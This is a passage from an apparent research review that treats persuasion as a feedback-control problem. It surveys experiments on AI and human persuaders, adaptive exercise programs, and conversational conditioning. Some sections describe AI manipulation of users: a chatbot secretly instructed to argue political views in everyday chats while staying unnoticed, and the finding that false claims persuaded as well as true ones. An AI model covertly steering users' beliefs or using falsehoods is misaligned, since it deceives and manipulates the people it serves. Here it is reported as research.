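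In the shower example, yoking would mean copying one guest's tap movements in the room next door. The first guest's water starts 10° too cold, and their tap adds half a degree per mark, so by feeling the water they end up turning it 20 marks. If the second shower starts equally cold and has the same tap, the copied movements bring its water to the right temperature. If its tap adds a full degree per mark, the water ends up 10° too hot. Copying works less well the more the two systems differ, so a yoked experiment would also show how much people differ in the messages they need. If nearly everyone responded to the same arguments, Ben would do about as well as Anna.

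If Ben asks a question and the next message ignores it, he may become annoyed or suspicious, which would make feedback look more valuable than it is. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling everyone that they will receive a series of messages and can comment on each, but should not expect answers. The chatbot would still use Anna's comments to choose its next argument for her.

The experiment would also need to be large. Argyle and colleagues had about 300 people in each condition and could detect differences of 1.5 to 2 points. Detecting differences half that size would take about four times as many people, or roughly 1,200 per condition.

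No published study appears to have run this test. Walter's experiment is the closest, because everyone had access to the same arguments. But the live persuaders also chose, worded and ordered those arguments, and nobody received messages written for someone else.

Researchers can also change the signal that a persuader receives. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot argued with people in virtual reality and adapted what it said to their heart rate and pupil size. Such experiments could show whether a richer signal helps a persuader who already reads replies, but this one had only 24 participants, far too few to detect an effect of two or three points.

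### AI against expert persuaders

One might expect expert human persuaders to read replies especially well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared such experts with AI in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. AI developers have since released stronger models.

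Three of the experiments measured opinions on UK policies. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the AI persuaders moved people by about 13 points. None of the human groups came close:

- 132 ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points.
- 19 professional canvassers, whose typical career total was about 10,000 conversations, managed 6.9.
- 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants managed 7.2.
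- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3.

The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects across the first two experiments exceeded the AI average.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

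These are large effects for a short conversation, but they fall well short of reliable control. Among people who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The effects also faded, and in the 2025 experiments only 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation decision. A persuader who wanted a lasting change would have to keep returning to correct this drift.

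### Stronger messages or better feedback?

The 2026 experiments also show where much of the AI's advantage came from. The AI's replies were about five times as long as the debaters' and took less than a second to write, while the debaters took about a minute and a half. So in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI persuader limited to the debaters' message length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who then tried again. The figures in the table are approximate, and some of those for claims and effects were calculated from the published differences between groups.

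| Persuader | Words per message | Time to reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 3 | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 5 | 9.7 points |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | 12 | 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 second | 37 | 14 points |

With the limits in place, the AI's estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

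Hackenburg and colleagues needed feedback to impose the word limit. The models followed length instructions only loosely, and some wrote too much while others wrote too little. Each day, the researchers compared a model's average so far with the target and set a new instruction to make up the difference. If *E* is the target average, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of conversations already completed, the new instruction is

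(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, if a model had averaged 61 words per message halfway through and the target was 51, the next instruction would be to write 41 words. The final average was 55 words, close to the target even though nobody could predict the length of any particular message.

The two versions of the AI had almost the same number of turns, 6.4 with the limits and 6.5 without, so they had about equally many opportunities to read a reply and respond. Removing the limits mainly strengthened the input, and it added 4.2 points. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the limits also slowed the AI down, and a longer message has more room to answer a person's particular objection. But the gain is large enough to cast doubt on feedback as the explanation for the 2025 results. Suppose that each doubling of the text adds the same number of points. Going from about 352 words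 to about 1,911, the totals for the two versions, added 4.2 points, so going from a 200-word message to a 614-word conversation would add about 2.8. The measured advantage of conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points. This is a rough comparison between different studies and models, but it shows that extra text could account for most of that advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's success mainly to the number of factual claims it makes. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the model o3 likewise succeeded with real people by giving them a lot of information, without working out what information they lacked. If more information moves almost everyone in the same direction, a persuader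 gains little from reading each person's replies.

Two findings count against relying on this explanation alone. First, the coached debaters matched the limited AI with fewer than half as many claims, and in fewer turns, so they must have been doing something else well. They may have read replies better or chosen stronger arguments, but we can't tell which from the study. Second, Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models with 19,145 participants and found that instructions to use more information helped some models but hurt OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 increased the share of people taking the desired side by 17 percentage points without those instructions and by 13 with them.

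In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's suspicion that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. A persuader who kept using whatever worked would therefore have little reason to prefer true claims.

The human persuaders also differed surprisingly little from one another. Within each group, true ability typically differed by less than about a point, far less than the gap between humans and AI. If reading replies helped a lot in these chats, the people who were good at it should have been noticeably more persuasive. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts. But the two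 people were strangers typing a few short messages, without tone of voice or facial expressions, so even someone very good at reading people had few cues to use.

The debaters also received coaching, which gave them a different kind of feedback. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practice against the AI, see its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They could also see how far each of those conversations had shifted the other person's view. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The true change could plausibly range from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5.

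In control terms, this was an attempt to improve the outer loop, which adjusts the persuader's general approach, rather than the inner loop, which responds to each reply. The signal was also weak, because each debater had only about 20 past conversations to learn from, each with a single score that did not show which message had worked. The disappointing result therefore suggests that persuaders learn slowly from overall scores, but it provides little evidence about what they could do if they read the person better during the conversation.

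Information collected in advance has not helped much either. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the AI's arguments, using people's starting opinions, their reasons for holding them and, in some cases, details such as age and party. Personalization added only 0.4 points on average. One possible reason is that the AI could pick up much of the same information from the replies. That can't explain why Argyle and colleagues' tailored message did no better than the generic one, since its readers never replied.

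The most promising sign for feedback comes from another part of the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 past conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points for open-source models, but by an average of only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models.

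Conversations with selected replies contained about one more factual claim. Across the different prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, so this would explain only a small part of the 2.3-point increase. The rest may have come from a better fit with what the person had just said, or from arguments that would have worked better on anyone. Scoring the drafts without the person's replies could have separated these two explanations, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

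## How do noise, delay and scarce openings limit steering?

Steering is easier for the guest in the shower example than for a persuader. The guest can feel the water accurately, notices the effect of each adjustment before making the next, and can turn the tap as often as they like. A persuader has to judge beliefs from ambiguous replies, may care about a decision that is still weeks away, and may get few chances to bring the subject up. The shower example can also show how much noise and delay impair steering. The best evidence on scarce openings is a field experiment from 2026.

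### Noisy readings call for smaller steps

Write *g* for *bk*, the fraction of the error that one adjustment removes. When the guest's readings are accurate, *g* = 1 is ideal, because it removes the whole error in one turn. Now suppose the guest misjudges the temperature by a random amount each turn. The guest corrects the misjudgment along with the real error, so

*e*(next) = (1 − *g*)*e* − *g* × misjudgment.

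The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds a new one. Let *s*² be the variance of the misjudgments, which is their average squared size. If each misjudgment is independent of the others, the variance of the water's error, *V*, settles at the level where shrinking and adding balance:

*V* = (1 − *g*)²*V* + *g*²*s*², which gives *V* = *gs*² / (2 − *g*).

The table uses misjudgments with a typical size of 2° (*s* = 2). The typical error is the square root of *V*.

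| *g* | Typical error in the long run | Turns to cut a 10° error to 1°, ignoring noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5° | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.7° | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.2° | 4 |
| 1 | 2.0° | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.5° | 4 |

With *g* = 1, the guest reacts fully to every misjudgment, and the water temperature is never more accurate than a single reading. With *g* = 0.1, each reading has little influence and the misjudgments mostly cancel out, but the guest needs 22 turns. The political conversations in the previous section lasted about seven turns, after which a guest with *g* = 0.1 would still have almost half of the original error left.

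A guest can do better by starting with large steps and making them smaller. If *g* is 1 on the first turn, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the error after *n* turns is the average of the *n* misjudgments. Its typical size is *s*/√*n*, or about 0.8° after seven turns. But by then the guest hardly reacts, so if the tank starts to cool, the water will cool with it. A persuader who tries very different approaches early on and then settles into one would likewise be slow to notice that a friend had talked the customer out of the purchase.

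Averaging removes only random errors. It doesn't help the guest with the numb hand, whose readings are all 2° too warm.

### What people believe, report and say

A persuader hears what someone says, and a researcher usually sees what someone reports on a rating scale. Neither exactly matches what the person believes. A customer who privately puts the chance of buying a car at 30% may circle 4 out of 10 on a form after thinking about the car's good points, and tell the salesperson that it sounds great. The customer might have circled 2 on another day, and errors like that average out over many readings. Averaging doesn't correct for politeness, which always makes the answer too favorable. A salesperson who takes a polite answer at face value will stop too early, just as a thermostat mounted above a radiator turns off the heat before the room is warm.

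People's reports of what they do can mislead in the same way. *Effects of a web-based personalized intervention on physical activity in European adults* compared exercise advice with different degrees of personalization. People who received more personalized advice reported larger increases in activity, but the accelerometers they wore, which record movement, showed similar small changes in every group. A program that adjusted its advice according to the self-reports would have counted personalization as effective and supplied more of it.

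Asking more often does not fully solve the problem either, because the question can affect the answer. Someone who has just rated their agreement at 70 may say 70 again to appear consistent, even if the last argument shifted their view.

### Belief after every message

Most persuasion experiments ask for opinions only before and after a conversation, so they don't measure how opinions change from message to message, which is what a persuader would most like to know. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before the chat, after each of the AI's messages, and at the end. The persuader, GPT-5, wrote messages of up to 300 characters, was allowed to lie, and argued against whichever side the participant had leaned toward at the start.

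The clearest results come from 84 people who each spent four turns discussing the statement "Social media are making people stupid." Moore and colleagues used a standard algorithm to sort their sequences of ratings into two groups. One group of 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's position on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer. They made most of that change early, then drifted partway back and settled.

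A persuader who could see these ratings would probably know within a message or two which kind of person they were talking to. For the first kind, the gain is close to zero, and pressing harder when the ratings don't move will only make the persuader more annoying. For the second kind, early ratings exaggerate the eventual change, so a salesperson who stopped at the moment of greatest enthusiasm would overestimate what they had achieved.

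There may not be two kinds of people, since the algorithm had to produce two groups, and Moore and colleagues say the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Noise could also account for some of the early movement. Suppose someone who usually rates their agreement at about 70 happens to start at 85. If the AI argues against the statement and the next rating is back at 70, the 15-point drop looks like persuasion. A group that did the same rating task while chatting about something else would show how often this happens, but the study had only nine such people. Still, a 44-point shift is too large for noise to explain easily.

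People's starting beliefs didn't predict their final beliefs well. In the same 84 conversations, Moore and colleagues also asked about several related beliefs, then used one person's outcome to predict that of another who had started with similar beliefs. The predictions were off by about 15 points on average across the main belief and the related ones. Their best simulation of a person did only slightly better, at about 14. A persuader could therefore learn a good deal from ratings taken during a conversation that they couldn't learn from a survey beforehand, although a real persuader gets replies instead of ratings.

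A steering program can avoid the noise in people's responses by practicing on simulated people, as the choice-steering programs of Dezfouli and colleagues did. The easiest way to simulate a person is to tell an ordinary language model to play one, but Moore and colleagues found a problem with this. Their simulated people changed their ratings about 8 points more on average when the persuader just repeated that the statement was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the case. Training on them would therefore teach a persuader to repeat claims.

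### Late readings cause overshooting

Suppose now that the guest's readings are accurate but late. The shower is at the end of a long pipe, so the water the guest feels left the tap one turn ago. Each adjustment responds to the previous error instead of the present one:

*e*(next) = *e* − *g* × *e*(previous).

In the table, the water has been 10° too cold for some time when the guest starts, and a minus sign again means it is too hot.

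| Turn | *g* = 0.25 | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10° | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| 1 | 7.5° | 5° | 0° | −2° |
| 2 | 5° | 0° | −10° | −14° |
| 3 | 3.1° | −2.5° | −10° | −11.6° |
| 4 | 1.9° | −2.5° | 0° | 5.2° |
| 5 | 1.1° | −1.3° | 10° | 19.1° |
| 6 | 0.6° | 0° | 10° | 12.9° |

With *g* = 1, the first adjustment is exactly right. But the guest still feels cold water and makes the same adjustment again, which leaves the water 10° too hot. The guest feels the heat too late to avoid the next swing, so the temperature goes up and down forever. Without the delay, the same *g* corrected the temperature in one turn.

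A one-turn delay cuts the largest stable value of *g* from 2 to 1. For a delay of *d* turns, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), with the angle in radians, which gives about 0.62 at two turns and 0.28 at five. Avoiding any overshoot requires a smaller *g*, at most 0.25 for a one-turn delay.

Delay also increases the effect of noise. At *g* = 0.5, a delay of one turn raises the variance that noise causes from 0.33*s*² to 0.6*s*².

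A persuader who reacts to outdated signals makes the same mistake as the guest. Some customers need a night to think an argument over. If the salesperson sees only that the customer still looks doubtful and repeats the argument more forcefully, the customer may feel pressured by the second attempt, when the first had been enough. Or the salesperson offers a second discount to someone the first had already won over.

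The simplest remedy is to wait until each adjustment has taken effect before making another. This restores the original loop at a slower pace. A guest in a hurry can instead keep track of the adjustments that have not yet taken effect and allow for them. This requires forecasting their effects, but a crude model of the tap is enough. Waiting is often impractical when the delay is a month rather than a minute, so a persuader whose results arrive late has more reason to forecast.

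### From talk to behavior

The longest delays are usually between a conversation and the behavior it was meant to change. A campaigner wants a vote on election day and a doctor wants the patient to take a test, but during the conversation they can observe only what the person says. If what people say predicts their behavior poorly, the feedback loop controls their words instead of their behavior, much as a thermostat in a warm hallway regulates the hallway and leaves the bedroom cold. The cancer-screening trial described earlier, for example, measured how strongly people intended to be screened, not how many went.

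Some of the effect may be lost before it changes what a person intends to do. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found AI about as persuasive as human communicators overall, but comparatively weak at changing intentions, as opposed to perceptions and attitudes.

Influence can also be lost between intention and action. 2 Minute Medicine's *App based physical activity intervention may have a limited role among women* summarizes a trial with 619 women who had experienced a high blood pressure disorder during pregnancy. One group received general health information. The others used apps that added either motivational interviewing techniques or tools such as goal setting and planning. The apps made the women psychologically readier to exercise but didn't increase their moderate-to-vigorous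 activity. The women were already active, which left less room for improvement.

*Bloom* (2025) found a similar split with an AI exercise coach. People who used the coach improved more than a comparison group on several measures of their mindset about exercise, and they made more personalized and varied plans. The mindset scores alone would have been good reason to think the coach was succeeding, but the step counts were less encouraging. Both groups walked more than before, though the coached group's increase was smaller by about 700 steps a day, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of people getting the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% with the coach and from 41% to 71% without it.

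These trials show that the signals available in a conversation can improve while the behavior stays the same. None of them measures how often intentions in general turn into actions.

A persuader can avoid much of this problem by asking for the decision on the spot. In the charity experiment described earlier, people decided how much of their bonus to donate as part of the study, so there was little time for a good intention to fade. A salesperson who offers a discount only to customers who sign today shortens the same delay.

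### Steering people who want to be steered

Programs that encourage walking can measure the behavior directly, with a wristband that gives an accurate step count every day, and their users have usually chosen the goal. If feedback doesn't help under these conditions, it is unlikely to do much for a persuader who has to guess an unwilling person's beliefs.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of this kind, which randomly assigned 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages. The other three received messages from the same set of 155, which addressed common obstacles to exercise such as poor planning or lack of company. A program chose the messages and their timing at random for the first of these three groups. For the second, it followed fixed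 rules based on each person's answers to a survey about their obstacles. For the third, it used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices lead to better results.

The table shows how many more daily steps the adaptive group gained than each other group. The 7,711 people in the analysis had averaged about 5,600 steps a day before the study.

| Adaptive messages compared with | First month | Second month |
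|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Messages chosen by survey answers | +238 | +135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month, but only the difference from the group without messages was still significant in the second. Neither the random messages nor the survey-based ones clearly increased walking.

This comes closer than any of the conversation experiments to isolating the value of feedback, because three groups drew on the same messages and only the method of choosing them differed. Feedback did better than random choice, but the gain was only about 4% of the starting step count in the first month and under 3% in the second. Some of that gain may have come from improving the program's crude model rather than from adapting to individuals, since a program that learned only which messages and times of day work best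 for most people would also beat random choice. The survey-based group adds to the evidence that information collected in advance helps little.

Comparisons with the group that received no messages are less reliable than the other comparisons. The analysis included only people with enough step data throughout the study, and more people withdrew from this group than from the others, probably because they could tell they weren't getting messages.

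A few research teams have gone further and applied control engineering directly. In the YourMove trial, which Kim, Mansour-Assi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention*, 386 inactive adults wear a smartwatch for a year. The program for half of the design works in stages:

1. It varies each person's daily step goal and the reward points for reaching it, to find out how that person responds.
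2. It uses the data to fit a mathematical model of that one person, including the effects of things like stress, busyness and the weather.
3. Each day, it predicts how the person would respond to different goals and rewards, and picks a combination that should bring them closer to a healthy level, such as 8,000 steps.
4. It compares the prediction with what the person did and takes the difference into account in later choices.

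For instance, the program may offer more points if someone stops responding to the goals. The comparison group has a fixed daily goal and fixed points, with the same maximum payment of $50.

*Data-Driven Mobile Health* (2025) describes the engineering behind this approach, which uses model-predictive control. *Healthy Mom Zone Adaptive Intervention With a Novel Control System* describes a similar program for managing weight gain in pregnancy. The program begins with an open-loop phase, builds a model of each woman, and then increases her support when she is likely to leave her target range, which is 0.23 to 0.32 kg a week for women who start out overweight.

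These engineers had accurate daily measurements and cooperative participants, yet they chose to build individual forecasts rather than use a simple rule, such as raising the goal after a good week and lowering it after a bad one. Kim and colleagues expected results by early 2026, but none appear to have been published, so it is still unknown whether the extra effort helps. Even a clear success would leave some doubt about the cause, because only the adaptive group gets a separate tool for trying out exercise strategies.

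### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A persuader who wants to remain unnoticed has to wait for the subject to come up, whereas a step-counting program can send a message every day because its users expect one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot can achieve when it has to wait in this way.

They built a general-purpose chatbot, with features like those of ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After about four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

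- 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the normal version.
- 632 people also used the normal version, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give persuasion a good chance, since few people have firm opinions about it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. The secret instructions told the chatbot to bring it up only where it fit naturally, at most once per conversation, and to make its case in a sentence or two. If a second AI model classified a closing paragraph on basic income as forced, the system deleted it before the user saw it. All participants were paid for each week they had at least ten conversations.

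| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in the direction argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the weekly surveys showed no sign of it growing. It was far too small to see in any one person. An average change of 0.05 points would result if one person in twenty moved by one point and everyone else stayed put. A persuader adjusting to that signal would mostly be reacting to noise.

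In a separate experiment, the chatbot's two underlying models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single overt conversation, so the chatbot itself was not the problem.

Part of the explanation is that many people never encountered the argument. Over the eight weeks, 40% of the covert group had no conversation in which basic income came up, and the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested conversation starters to everyone's home page. This nearly doubled the share within three weeks. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken another 11 weeks. In control terms, this was a slow feedback loop on exposure, and it had some success.

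Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Other political topics would have offered fewer openings. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

The chatbot also left most of its openings unused. By one classifier's estimate, each person had about 18 conversations over the eight weeks in which basic income could have come up, and the chatbot mentioned it in 11% of them. Some of the scarcity therefore came from the need to stay covert. Even with this restraint, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than users of the normal chatbot to say that their chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

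Rare exposure doesn't explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would offer many openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who offered few, but were no more persuaded.

The arguments were short, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the overt chat. With a little over two mentions per person, the covert group read about 120 words on the subject on average in eight weeks. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, this would have produced a change of about 0.2 standard deviations, six times the measured change. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade less than the same words in a discussion of the topic.

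Timing also favored the overt conversation. Its participants rated their views immediately afterward, while most people in the covert group had last encountered the argument days or weeks before. Among people who had an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure. This subgroup wasn't randomly chosen, so the comparison is only suggestive. The overt group may also have been more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since the attempt to persuade them was obvious. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

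The experiment tested scarce openings more than feedback. The chatbot had information about which side each person started on and waited for a suitable moment, but its instructions never changed in response to how people reacted to its earlier remarks. A version that kept track of which arguments had interested someone and returned to them later might have done better, though it would still have needed a reason to bring up the subject.

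### How often would a persuader need an opening?

The interval between openings matters because a shift in opinion can fade, as it did in an earlier test on the same platform. For about a week, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media and mental health. The chatbot argued to some users that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided argument moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced account. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, about 60% of the original. After nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

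Suppose every push has the same effect and fades at that rate, losing 40% every three weeks. With one push every three weeks, the total effect just after each push would be 1, then 1 + 0.6, then 1 + 0.6 + 0.36, and so on. The total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the effect of a single push. More frequent openings raise this limit.

| Time between openings | Share of the effect left at the next opening | Largest total effect, in single pushes |
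|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 84% | 6.4 |
| 3 weeks | 60% | 2.5 |
| 8 weeks | 26% | 1.3 |

In the covert group, people averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, or about one every seven weeks. At that rate, the effect of one such conversation has mostly faded before the next. Tracking the person's opinion more accurately wouldn't help much, because the chatbot would still have few chances to correct it.

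The ceiling would be lower if people responded less to each repetition. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italian adults each discuss one topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) with an AI model in four weekly conversations of ten turns each. Participants' convictions stayed anchored to their initial opinions despite the repeated arguments, an effect the researchers call inertia. But the study encouraged participants to look for mistakes in what the AI wrote, which may have made them harder to persuade. Some people, particularly those who trusted AI more, reported larger changes of opinion.

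Openings are much less scarce when someone comes to discuss the subject the persuader cares about, as a customer in a car showroom does. This seems to be unusual in politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the US midterm elections. They add that people who do bring up politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, and that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

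## What happens when the person notices and adapts?

Unlike a boiler controlled by a thermostat, a customer can realize that a salesperson is steering them and disrupt the feedback loop in several ways. The gain can shrink or reverse, so that a compliment that pleased the customer an hour ago now has little effect or puts them off. The customer can also reply strategically, for example by hesitating after seeing that hesitation brings discounts. Finally, the customer can leave, which ends the salesperson's influence.

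Suppose the guest in the shower example keeps *k* = 1, but the gain *b* starts at 0.5° per mark on the tap and drops by 0.2 after every adjustment.

| Turn | Gain *b* | Error after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10° |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5° |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.5° |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.2° |
| 4 | −0.1 | 3.5° |
| 5 | −0.3 | 4.5° |
| 6 | −0.5 | 6.8° |

The guest makes good progress, stalls, and then loses ground by continuing. The best plan is to stop after three turns, with almost a third of the error left. The methods described earlier for finding an unknown sign don't solve this problem, because they assume that testing the plant doesn't change its gain. With a person, each test may reduce goodwill, so a salesperson who tries another compliment to check whether compliments still work may cause them to stop working.

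Strategic replies corrupt the measurement instead, and as Black's amplifier showed, feedback can't correct errors in the measurement. If a customer always sounds less keen than they are, a salesperson who trusts the replies will keep improving the offer long after the customer would have bought.

### Recognizing a tactic

The persuasion knowledge model, published by the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright in 1994, is the standard account of how people respond to persuasion attempts. They argued that people draw on what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself. Persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about which tactics persuaders use, why those tactics work and how to cope with them. People build it up over a lifetime from family, friends, and dealings with advertisers and salespeople.

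The part of the model that matters most for a feedback loop is what Friestad and Wright called a change of meaning. A salesperson who asks after a customer's daughter by name seems thoughtful until the customer notices the name in a file on the salesperson's screen. From then on, the customer hears the same question as a tactic. The same input now has a different effect, and the customer may also reconsider earlier remarks that seemed friendly.

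In the model, people may recognize a tactic without resisting it. Friestad and Wright saw targets as people with aims of their own, and a customer who spots a sales pitch may go along with it because they want the car. Recognition therefore makes the gain harder to predict but doesn't always lower it.

Pressure can reverse the gain even when the person has nothing against the message. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance, people who feel that someone is taking away their freedom to choose want to restore it, and may choose the opposite to do so. A mild suggestion could then move someone toward the target while a forceful one moves them away. This is a problem for proportional control, because a persuader who used it would push hardest on the people who disagreed most.

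In 1985, Gerald Patterson and Marion Forgatch observed something similar in therapy sessions where parents were being taught to manage difficult children. They coded the sessions turn by turn. Parents were more likely than usual to resist, for instance by arguing or changing the subject, just after the therapist had taught or confronted them. They were less likely to resist after the therapist had supported them or encouraged them to talk. The order of events could be misleading, since a therapist who senses resistance coming may become more directive. So in a second study, therapists deliberately switched back and forth between a more and a less directive style, and parents resisted more when the therapist was more directive.

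Both studies were small, and resistance during a session doesn't mean that the treatment failed. Patterson and Forgatch called their finding a paradox, because a therapist has to teach parents something to change how they behave. The finding also suggests that a loop could become unstable if a therapist responds to resistance with more instruction, which provokes more resistance and leads to still more instruction. Motivational interviewing avoids this by letting people voice their own reasons for change, but the chatbot version that Argyle and colleagues tested was often their weakest method, so avoiding resistance is evidently not enough to persuade someone.

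### Steering talk by agreeing

In the 1950s, some psychologists thought they had found a way to steer what people say without them noticing. They used operant conditioning, in which a behavior becomes more frequent because a reward follows it. Joel Greenspoon asked students to say whatever single words came to mind and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. The students produced more plural nouns, and few could say what he had been rewarding.

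Another 1955 experiment studied ordinary conversation instead of single words. In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, Verplanck had 17 students talk to friends, roommates and others for half an hour about subjects ranging from Marxism to the entertainer Liberace. The students didn't reveal that this was an experiment, and they secretly counted statements of opinion, which they recognized by openings such as "I think" or "It seems to me". In some ten-minute periods they rewarded every opinion by agreeing with it or paraphrasing it. In others they either stayed silent or disagreed.

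| People | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | No reward: 32% | Agreement or paraphrase: 56% | Silence or disagreement: 33% |
| 7 | Agreement: 57% | Silence: 30% | Agreement: 60% |

The percentages are the median share of a person's statements that were opinions. All 24 people gave opinions more often when the student rewarded them for it, and 21 did so less often when the rewards stopped. The total amount of talk hardly changed. The students had a fixed response to each kind of remark and didn't need to know what the other person would say next. They steered how often people gave opinions, not which opinions they held.

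Verplanck reported that nobody showed signs of knowing that a student was manipulating their behavior. His procedure partly ensured this, because it required students to abandon the experiment if the other person became suspicious. People who suspected nothing still reacted when the rewards stopped. Some grew angry or complained that the student seemed uninterested, and seven fell silent or left the room before the ten minutes were up.

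Later researchers questioned whether people in such experiments were really unaware. Don Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment in 1961 and asked people afterward what they had been thinking. None mentioned plural nouns, but many had thought they were supposed to keep naming things of the same kind, and these were the people who produced more plurals. Someone who says "rubies", hears "mmm-hmm" and goes on to "emeralds" and "diamonds" is following a wrong theory that happens to produce the rewarded words. If Dulany was right, the students were trying to work out what the experimenter wanted and provide it. People willing to cooperate in this way are easy to steer, but the same ability to guess the aim could help an unwilling person resist.

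In *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962), Verplanck replied that the test of conditioning is whether behavior changes when rewards start and stop, not what people say about it. A persuader who cares only about behavior could accept that test, but it doesn't settle whether the method would work on someone who had guessed the persuader's aim and disliked it.

A more basic problem was the reliability of the data. Nathan Azrin and three colleagues repeated the conversation experiment in 1961, again with students as the experimenters. Some students reported the expected result, but those whom the researchers had led to expect the opposite reported the opposite, and some admitted that they had made up data. Verplanck's students had counted the opinions themselves while conversing, and only one had used a tape recorder. They had all studied conditioning, so they could easily have guessed which result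 he expected. His experiment is therefore weak evidence that agreement steers a conversation, and weaker evidence that it does so unnoticed, although none of this proves that his students invented anything.

### When knowing doesn't protect

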